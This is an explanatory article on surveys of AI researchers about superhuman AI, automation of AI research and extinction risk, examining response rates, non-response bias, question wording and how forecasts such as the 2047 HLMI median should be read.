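# What AI researchers say in surveys about superhuman AI, self-improvement and the order of safety work

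## The main surveys, their terms and the people who answer them

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers usually cover when machines will match or outdo people at their work, whether AI will then speed up its own development, and how much weight safety research should get. Computer scientists have answered such surveys since 1972. Two projects dominate the field today. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month since June 2025.

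To interpret a survey result, a reader needs to know who answered, when they answered and how the questions were worded.

### The terms

*Human-level AI* is the oldest and loosest of the terms. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalog last updated in January 2024, quotes the wording of ten polls, and hardly any two match. The British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked in 1972 about a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". People at a 2009 conference answered a question about passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who ran polls in 2012 and 2013, meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A respondent could consistently expect these three events to happen decades apart.

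AI Impacts uses a stricter event, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes plumbing and surgery as well as desk work. Respondents leave out only those aspects of a job that require a human by their nature, such as sitting on a jury, and they judge what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them. Other pollsters have used the same initials for weaker events, so HLMI dates from different surveys may not be comparable.

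AI Impacts asked a smaller share of its respondents about *full automation of labor*, the point when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) wrongly describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and leave adoption aside.

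*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work. LEAP's eighth round, summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), used a more precise definition. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. An AI that cannot do physical tasks might be AGI in this sense, but it could not be HLMI.

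*Superintelligence* refers to a later stage, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. AI Impacts covers it by asking how likely it is that AI vastly better than humans at all professions will exist two years and thirty years after HLMI.

*Automation of AI research* means AI systems doing the work of the people who design, train and test AI systems. AI Impacts asks about modest steps toward this, such as a system that downloads an open language model and trains it further without help, and about the year when "AI researcher" becomes a fully automatable occupation. In 2023, respondents skipped one version of the occupation question more than any other item, though 90% of the people who saw it answered.

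An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which automated AI research produces better AI, and each round goes faster than the one before. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey read an argument that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They then say how likely they think the argument is to be broadly correct. The argument is about technology in general, which makes it a bigger claim than faster progress in AI alone.

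Medians and averages come up often in these surveys. The *median* is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If three people say 2030, 2045 and 2100, the median is 2045, but the average is about 2058 because the one late guess raises it. "The median expert" is not a particular person, since a different person may give the middle answer to each question.

A researcher who answers "50% by 2045" thinks the event is as likely to come by 2045 as to come later or never. She may still see a fair chance of it within a few years. The best-known figure from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, comes from merging many people's probability curves into one, and that curve reaches 10% as early as 2027. A survey result like this doesn't mean that half of all researchers expect the event by the stated year.

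### Four ways of asking

The simplest method is to hand a questionnaire to the people at one meeting. It costs little, and attendees tend to reply. At a 2012 conference on AGI, 65% did. But attendees are self-selected. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect optimism from people who work on building general AI: those who think the goal is near are more likely to take up the work, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. On the other hand, no one else's work is closer to the question.

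A mass survey goes to everyone who has published at the big conferences, whether or not they care about the long-run future of AI. It reaches a broad range of researchers, but the response rate is low and each respondent spends perhaps only 15 minutes on it.

Interviews reach far fewer people than surveys but can bring out their reasons. Alexander Kruel questioned 37 researchers in 2011 and 2012. Around the same time, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked roughly ten experts how far their own subfield had progressed toward human ability in twenty years. That question is about the past, so it is closer to what they know. In both cases the wording varied between conversations, which makes the answers hard to combine.

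A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly. Only this method can show whether answers shifted between two dates because people changed their minds or because different people replied. It also lets the organizers score each member's short-range forecasts against what happened. But panels are expensive, and members drop out.

### From Michie's poll to a monthly panel

Michie's 67 respondents were computer scientists working in or near AI. Fewer than a third expected human-level machines within twenty years. The next survey AI Impacts lists is from 2005. Its 26 respondents had contributed to government-backed reports on converging technologies, and few of them worked on AI.

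Several small polls followed, mostly at meetings. One at the AGI-09 conference had 21 replies. Müller and Bostrom got 170 replies by polling four groups: visitors to a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, visitors to the 2012 AGI conference, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred top researchers in the field. Response rates ranged from 10% among the Greek members to 65% among the AGI conference visitors, who were also the most enthusiastic group.

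Surveys became larger in 2016, when AI Impacts and its collaborators wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and ICML. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers from the same two conferences in 2019 but changed many of the questions. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used almost the same wording as the 2016 survey, and AI Impacts ran a larger round in 2023 and a fourth in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, dated October 2025, that the 2024 results were "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large expert survey. By then LEAP had been collecting forecasts for more than half a year.

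| Date | Survey | Who answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 67 computer scientists | not listed |
| 2009 | AGI-09 conference | 21 attendees | not listed |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 people in four groups | 10% to 65% by group |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 conference authors | 21% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 524 conference authors | 20% |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 conference authors | 17% |
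| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 conference and journal authors | 15% |
| 2025 | LEAP | 339 experts | roughly 7% (estimate, explained below) |

Samples have grown and response rates have fallen, as usually happens when surveys expand. A large mailing list includes people with no special interest in the subject, who are the most likely to ignore an email about it.

### How AI Impacts reached 2,778 authors

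For the 2023 round, AI Impacts listed everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The previous round had covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and included a random half of the researchers who published there because a second survey team was sharing the addresses. The 2023 list had about 21,800 names. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 messages bounced or failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded.

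Grace and colleagues first tested payment on a tenth of the list, offering half of that group $50 or an equal donation to charity and the other half nothing. The half offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. They put the median time to complete the survey at 16 minutes, so $50 works out to nearly $190 an hour. They sent at least four reminders before the survey closed on October 24, 2023.

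Although 2,778 people took the survey, fewer answered each question about dates, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by giving most questions to random subsets of respondents. The HLMI forecast draws on answers from 1,714 people, the forecast for full automation of labor on 774, and each dated forecast for a specific task, such as folding laundry, on about 250. In the January 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years.

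A 15% response rate is ordinary for this kind of survey. An older analysis of 199 surveys, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median of 26% and much lower rates for long mailing lists, about 10% for those over 20,000. Still, 85% of the researchers contacted did not reply. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the results will be skewed. This is called *non-response bias*, and a larger sample does not correct it.

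AI Impacts tried to prevent nonresponse bias and then checked for it. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that strong views on, say, extinction would not affect who took part. This did little to hide the subject, because the emails linked to earlier rounds of the survey, which had received a lot of press coverage. Afterwards the team compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents using public information: gender, region, year of starting a PhD, citations, and whether they worked in industry or at a university.

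Respondents and non-respondents differed most in where they worked. People in industry were only 61% as common in the first group as in the second. Women were 66% as common, though they made up around a tenth of either group, and people in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. Most of these traits had no significant link to respondents' answers about HLMI, but region did. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the rest. The lower response rate in Asia therefore probably made the overall date too late, but only slightly, because 84% is close to the average.

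The shortage of industry people matters a good deal for questions about the automation of AI research, though little for a question about truck drivers. Staff at the leading companies can see how much of the research AI already does, which most academics cannot.

### How LEAP recruited 339 experts

LEAP's organizers define "expert" differently from AI Impacts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI, many of whom do no AI research. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three monthly surveys, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. People who build or study AI systems for a living are therefore a minority.

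The team recruited each group from its own lists. For computer scientists, it used the most-cited researchers, sorted by age so that younger ones were included, and researchers with top-rated papers at leading conferences. Economists came from citation rankings, a standing American panel of economists and conferences on the economics of AI. The industry list included contributors to the most advanced models and employees of heavily funded AI companies, and the policy list included research staff at think tanks. The team also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the hundred most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined, and let invitees recommend others, which added 172 names.

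The four lists held 4,013 names after the team extended them to fill gaps, and 280 of those people completed a survey. That is about 7%, if everyone on the lists was invited. The share ranged from about 11% of the policy people to 3.5% of those in industry. By contrast, the team invited 67 *superforecasters*, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, to join the panel, and 60 took part. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

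The low take-up has something to do with the commitment LEAP requires. An expert who completes all twelve surveys in a year earns $2,000, or about $167 a survey, and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. The number of experts completing a survey still fell by 23% between the first round and the second, but by only 4% between the second and the third. A panel's sample therefore depends on both who joins and who keeps answering.

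LEAP has better information than AI Impacts about the first kind of selection, because Murphy and colleagues recorded the traits of the people they invited as well as of those who joined. The two groups hardly differed in experience and prominence. But staff of the top AI labs were 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded, while people with ties to effective altruism were 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. Effective altruism is a movement devoted to doing the most good per unit of money or effort, and many in it regard AI as a threat to human survival. The team deliberately defined these ties broadly, to include anyone whose own work is on AI safety or whose employer had taken money from the movement's funders.

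They corrected for this by *raking*, a standard technique in opinion polling. The pollster gives every respondent the same weight, then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the invited group on one trait, such as age. The pollster does the same for each of the other traits and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them at once. After raking, respondents with ties to effective altruism counted for 12% of the panel and top-lab staff for 16%, and the overall results hardly changed.

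That is somewhat reassuring, but 8% of the panel is fewer than thirty people, and raking about doubles the weight of each one's answers. If the lab employees who took part in LEAP think differently from those who didn't, raking gives more weight to their unrepresentative views without adding any information about the others.

### The charge of alarmism

When the preprint of the 2023 AI Impacts survey came out in January 2024, headlines focused on the median respondent's estimate that AI had a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from researchers who thought the survey was biased towards alarm.

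Some critics objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part but declined after reading them. He complained that several told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and that almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming story. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism that would cause it.

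Other criticisms were about who funds AI Impacts and who answers its survey. AI Impacts has had funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues included neither of the main AI ethics conferences. She also guessed that busy senior people ignore such emails, while junior people and those keen to be heard answer them.

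Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers take the existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask. She said the complaint about effective altruism was "probably hard to head off". She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to kill everyone, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than outsiders suppose. She and her co-authors also pointed to the longer list of venues and the larger sample.

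The complaint about the questions doesn't depend on who answered them, so even a 100% response rate wouldn't resolve it. The complaint about money is weaker than it seems, because Open Philanthropy supported both of the main projects. It also recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Shared funding is a good reason to check the methods, but it doesn't show which way any answers shifted, if they did.

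The remaining complaint is about the people surveyed. Mitchell guessed right about who replies. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. But seniority had little bearing on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, so more replies from senior researchers would probably not have changed that result much, unless those who replied differ from those who didn't. The four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 brought in people whose opinions closely resembled those of people from the original two. However, all six venues are technical, so their results don't show what people at ethics conferences would have said.

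Grace (2024) summarized the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader made the most damaging version of this criticism. The reader argued that many AI researchers are not worried, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently if they had. AI Impacts can point out that only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI, and only 10.3% about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These figures rule out a sample made up mostly of people preoccupied with the subject, but worried researchers could still be slightly overrepresented, since a person can feel uneasy about AI, and be a little more likely to click on the link, without having thought about it at length.

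Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If none of the 85% who didn't respond would have given it that high a chance, the share for the whole field would be about 9%. If all of them would have, it would be about 94%. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey answers alone don't rule out either.

The roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey are a much bigger source of uncertainty than the 492 who opened it and then left, perhaps put off by the questions as Dietterich was. Counting all 492 as unworried would lower the 58% to about 49%, which would still be a striking result.

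In LEAP's records, the closest thing to a direct test, people close to effective altruism were about twice as likely to respond as others. When Murphy and colleagues reduced that group to its proper share, the results barely changed, which suggests that this kind of over-representation need not distort a median very much. It is doubtful how far this applies to the AI Impacts survey, because LEAP's first three rounds dealt mostly with AI's capabilities, adoption and effects on work and society. On such questions, people in the movement may differ from their colleagues far less than they do on extinction. Learning what the researchers who didn't respond think would require getting answers from them, for instance by taking a small random sample, paying a good deal more than $50 each and asking only two or three questions.

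## How the wording of a question changes the answer

The survey results would depend on the wording of the questions even if every researcher on AI Impacts' mailing list had replied. A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by how a question is asked rather than what it asks about. To measure such effects, AI Impacts wrote more than one version of many questions and gave each version to a random share of respondents. Random groups of several hundred people should hold much the same opinions on average, so if two groups give very different answers, the wording is almost certainly the reason.

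### Every task or every occupation

In 2023, one group of respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and another forecast full automation of labor. The first question was about machines that outdo human workers at "every task", and the second was about machines that could do so in "any occupation". Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast that reaches a 50% chance in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation.

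Respondents put full automation of labor 69 years after HLMI, and all three rounds of the survey produced a gap in this direction. Full automation should come at the same time as HLMI or earlier. An occupation is a set of tasks, or one very complicated task, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. In *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, Jeffrey Heninger, who worked at AI Impacts during the 2022 and 2023 rounds, recalls that Katja Grace meant "task" to be broad enough to cover a whole occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, also calls the two questions "logically similar".

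| Survey | HLMI, 50% | Full automation, 50% | Gap | HLMI, 10% | Full automation, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2025 | 2036 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 2029 | 2050 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 2027 | 2037 |

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But because the assignment was random, each group would probably have given dates similar to the other group's if it had been asked the other question.

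Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a war or other catastrophe to halt research would give later dates when the question didn't rule it out. But the two forecasts are already ten years apart at the 10% mark, so respondents would have to think such a disruption likely within fourteen years of the survey. Heninger also doubts that people read the questions carefully enough to notice that the clause was missing.

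Another possibility is that respondents ignored the instruction about adoption. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which machines have taken the jobs, and employers may be slow to replace people even when they could. Some respondents probably did read it this way. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their RAND report, although they had much more time than the respondents. But if this were the whole explanation, most respondents would have to expect people to still be doing many jobs half a century or more after machines could do all of them better and more cheaply. This reading also doesn't easily explain why the forecasts for "surgeon" and "AI researcher" were later than the forecast for HLMI, since those questions asked only when the occupation would be "fully automatable".

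The survey has some evidence against one possible explanation, that respondents took "task" to mean mental work and "occupation" to include manual work, so that the gap measures how far robotics lags behind software. AI research is desk work, yet its date was among the latest. AI Impacts also asked the second group to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. If manual work were the obstacle, plumbers and electricians should have dominated the answers. The most common category was computer and mathematical occupations, with 91 answers, followed by scientists with 77, health practitioners with 56, and then management.

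Heninger's best guess is that the gap has something to do with what people imagine a "task" to be. He suggests they may think of something narrow and well specified. A job also involves deciding what needs doing and answering for the result. The forecasts about AI research fit this explanation fairly well. One task in the survey was to take a one-sentence research question, run the study and write a paper that a leading machine learning conference could accept. Respondents expected AI to be able to do this before HLMI, and expected the AI researcher's whole job to be automated after HLMI.

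The questions that came just before may have mattered as much as the definitions. People in the HLMI group first gave dates for four tasks out of a list of 39, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay, and the combined forecasts put all but six of the 39 within ten years. People in the other group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it, which the HLMI group didn't have to do. Someone who has just predicted that machines won't be able to do a judge's job until 2150 can't consistently say that they will be able to do every job by 2050.

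A commenter on Heninger's post suggested that respondents may put full automation far in the future because it would include chief executives and politicians, which amounts to AI taking over, and they'd rather not contemplate that. But "every task" includes everything that executives and politicians do, so the same reluctance should have made the HLMI forecasts later too.

The narrow reading of "task" and the effect of the earlier questions seem the most likely explanations for the gap, and both could easily contribute. Heninger suggests two tests. One is to ask the same people both questions and see whether the gap remains. The other is to check whether respondents who happened to be asked about hard tasks gave later HLMI dates than those asked about easy ones. The second test needs no new survey, because AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers.

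Researchers' answers about progress in their own areas of AI suggest that the HLMI date is closer to what they believe than the date for full automation. AI Impacts asked them how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. If an area covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 years for full automation. The projection is probably too long, since 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. The comparison is rough, because reaching human level separately in areas such as speech recognition and game playing would not in itself produce a machine that can do everything.

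There are other reasons to put less weight on the later date. It is based on fewer than half as many answers and has varied more between rounds. Half of the respondents gave no probabilities for anything more than fifty years away, so a date after 2100 depends heavily on the curve that AI Impacts fitted to their answers. Heninger is comfortable rounding 2116 to "maybe never". He also observes that most people who cite the survey mention only the HLMI result, although a random sample of the same researchers gave a very different answer to an equally direct question.

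### Three meanings of HLMI

The initials HLMI cause confusion because surveys use them for different terms. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that their median respondent saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" around 2040 to 2050. By this they meant a machine that could match or beat an ordinary person at the majority of occupations. Walsh (2017) used the same definition in his own survey, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang and colleagues used the initials for "human-level machine intelligence" and gave respondents a different definition.

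AI Impacts sets a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom, who asked only about matching a typical worker in most professions. It requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates are similar, but the researchers in 2023 expected AI to be capable of much more by then, so the similarity does not mean that opinion hardly changed between 2013 and 2023.

Sarma and colleagues mix up the two definitions. They write that estimates differed by more than 69 years when researchers answered about full automation of labor instead of about machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Nobody in the AI Impacts survey answered a question about most professions. The mistake makes a puzzling gap look unsurprising, because a machine that can do most jobs passably might well be decades away from doing all of them better than people. The summary of their own report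 correctly describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. Language models drafted most of the text. The report lists conflated concepts among the errors that its human reviewers had to correct, but they seem to have missed this one.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

A question about dates can take two forms. A *fixed-probabilities* question supplies the probabilities and asks for years: in how many years will there be a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI? A *fixed-years* question supplies the years and asks for probabilities: how likely is HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? (The other questions of this kind used 50 years in place of 40. The 40 was a slip in the 2016 survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

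The form of the question shouldn't change the answer, because a respondent who thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years can say so in either form. AI Impacts randomly assigned half the respondents to each form, and each person kept the same form throughout the survey.

In 2023, the 875 people asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040. The 837 people asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, by 2057. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found later dates when people were asked for probabilities. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups, and would have been seven years earlier or ten years later if AI Impacts had used only one form of the question.

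AI Impacts discusses the pattern on a page called *Chance date bias*. It isn't limited to AI researchers, since workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, also showed it when they forecast events in AI during preparation for the 2016 survey. But AI Impacts had not seen the effect on any other subject, and it doesn't know which form of the question gives more reliable answers.

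It isn't clear why people answer this way. One guess is that asking for the year in which HLMI will be 90% likely suggests that such a year exists and that a sensible person could name it. Respondents can write "never", but doing so takes extra effort. Asking for the probability within ten years doesn't suggest this, and a cautious person can give a low number all three times. No one has tested this guess in the AI Impacts data, and it doesn't show which group's answers were closer to what they believed.

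The 17-year difference between the forms is larger than the widely reported 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. The forms don't explain that drop, because AI Impacts used the same mix of them in both years. When Grace and colleagues looked only at fixed-probabilities respondents and left out the most extreme answers, they found that the average date had moved about 12 years closer, with a margin of error of roughly five years. The move toward earlier dates is therefore more reliable than the HLMI date itself. Comparisons between surveys by different organizations also need caution if one asked for years and the other for probabilities.

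### Four ways of asking about extinction

The often-quoted 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome comes from a question that nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered. Respondents were asked to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions directly about extinction.

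The first question asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeated the first and added "within the next 100 years". The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

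| What respondents judged | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI turns out "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI might wipe out humanity. Someone could also use a system they control to design a plague. The probability of extinction from loss of control therefore can't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI overall, but the median estimate for loss of control is twice as high.

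The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference between the two groups. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 5% is the next one below 10%. In the group that answered the first question, 47% of people gave 10% or more, so the median was 5%. In the second group, 51% did, so the median was 10%. The mean also rose, so there may be a small real effect, possibly because a named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Tim van Erven had complained that the survey named no mechanism, but the estimates were no lower where it did name one.

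Respondents gave lower probabilities when the question had a 100-year limit. That direction makes sense, because an event can't be more likely within a century than at any time. The drop was small, so either respondents think most of the danger falls within those 100 years or they paid little attention to the limit.

The long-run question has the lowest mean of the four by a wide margin, even though it tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which should raise the estimate if anything. This may be partly because respondents must divide 100% among five outcomes, so every point they give to extinction has to come from another outcome, which isn't the case when a question is about extinction alone.

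All four questions asked for percentages, and that format could matter more than any of the differences in the table. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. The median was 5% when the graduates answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events. AI Impacts didn't try the second format on its own respondents. Grace and colleagues think the format may affect AI researchers less than members of the public because researchers are trained in mathematics. They also note that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it, so reflection doesn't seem to lower the estimates. But people who are already worried are also more likely to spend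 time thinking about the subject.

When AI Impacts asked researchers for a percentage, the median answer was 5% or 10% under every wording it tried. These results don't support a distinction between 5% and 10%, or show how researchers would answer on a different scale.

### Naming a worry or rating a risk

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand because automated methods missed too much. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, which ranked sixteenth. Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The share mentioning existential risk was about the same in universities and in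 industry.

The answer in the article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes further than the evidence. A question about what worries someone *most* records only their top worry. A researcher might put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% and be nearly certain that AI will spread a great deal of misinformation during elections. She may well name misinformation, which is already happening. She would then be among the 97% in London and also among the 58% in the AI Impacts survey who gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%.

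The AI Impacts survey, which produced the 5% median, found this combination within a single sample. Besides the questions about extinction, it asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong ranked well down the list.

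An open question also favors whatever comes to mind first. Respondents typed a sentence or two, and few people list everything that troubles them, so the open question probably undercounts people with some concern about extinction. A closed question asks for a number even from people who may never have considered extinction, and answering zero can look overconfident. It therefore counts many people whose concern is faint.

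The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers, and Karanam acknowledges that the team's judgment shaped the categories. "Alignment and control", meaning worries about whether AI will follow human values, was a separate category with 4.0% of the answers, and "disempowerment" was another with 1.0%. One answer in the latter mentioned the "Eventual disempowerment of humans", which would count as equivalent to extinction in the AI Impacts questions if it were severe and permanent. Adding both categories to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, because the team put some answers in more than one category. Even at 8.4%, the London survey is good evidence that AI researchers are not preoccupied with the end of humanity, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

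### Forecasting what a panel will say

In its first round, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave its panelists three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was.

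When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that these numbers were not probabilities. Similarly, a candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote may have far more than a 55% chance of winning.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has probability *p*. If it happens, she expects a share *a* of the panel to recognize it. If it doesn't, she expects a share *b* to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect overall is

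*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

With *p* at 20%, *a* at 90% and *b* at 10%, this comes to 26%. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the expected share, 26%. With the same belief about AI, she might instead write 10%, the single most likely result, or misread the question and write 20%, her probability of rapid progress.

Readers can't work out *p* from the published figure alone. An expert who answered 23% with the same *a* and *b* would have a *p* of about 16%. If she expected 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" even without rapid progress, her *p* would be about 4%. If she expected nobody to do so, and 80% to recognize rapid progress if it came, her *p* would be about 29%.

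One superforecaster on the panel said publicly that he had misread the question. Others probably did too, because the descriptions of the scenarios ran to three and a half pages and didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were supposed to estimate. The published 23% is likely to be an average of answers to at least two different questions.

The researchers asked about a vote of the panel because people may well disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and LEAP needs a definite result to score forecasts and award prizes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. The critics replied that a single number can't separate a person's view of AI from her view of the panel. They suggested asking for the plain probability first and then adding a question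 about the panel that LEAP could score.

By early December 2025 the team had reworded the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and the critics accepted that it concerned one question out of eighteen. That question, however, came closest to asking how fast AI will advance overall.

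One critic also complained that LEAP offered no scenario slower than its slow one. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load the dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less than this still had to count it as slow progress, so the 28% covers everything from that scenario down to no progress at all. One of the report's authors agreed that the results needed the words "best matching" to make this clear. The same author said that some people thought the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

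LEAP's spring 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) also refers to the panel, but it is better constructed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen, if it does. Because a majority either will or won't agree, the first answer is a probability rather than a share of votes.

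The condition "if it happens" makes the year easy to misread. The median answers were 80% for the probability and 2050 for the year. A panelist who gave both answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, which is the 80% chance that it happens at all multiplied by the 50% chance that, if it does, it happens by then. Her even-odds date would be some years later. An AI Impacts date has no such condition, so the two kinds of date aren't directly comparable.

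The question also measures when a panel will recognize AGI, which may not be when AGI arrives. Under LEAP's definition, a system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody will be able to check that quickly, and panelists who couldn't agree in 2025 on what AI could already do may argue about it for years. This probably makes the dates later than the same people would give for AGI itself, though a panel could also be too easily impressed and agree too early. LEAP is due to run until 2028, so most respondents were forecasting the opinion of a panel that may no longer exist by the date they gave.

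The heading of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the round gives 2050 as the median forecast for the arrival of AGI, rather than for agreement that it has arrived. A footnote defines that date as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher bar than the 90th percentile used in the main text, and the footnote doesn't mention a vote.

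## How separate answers become one forecast date

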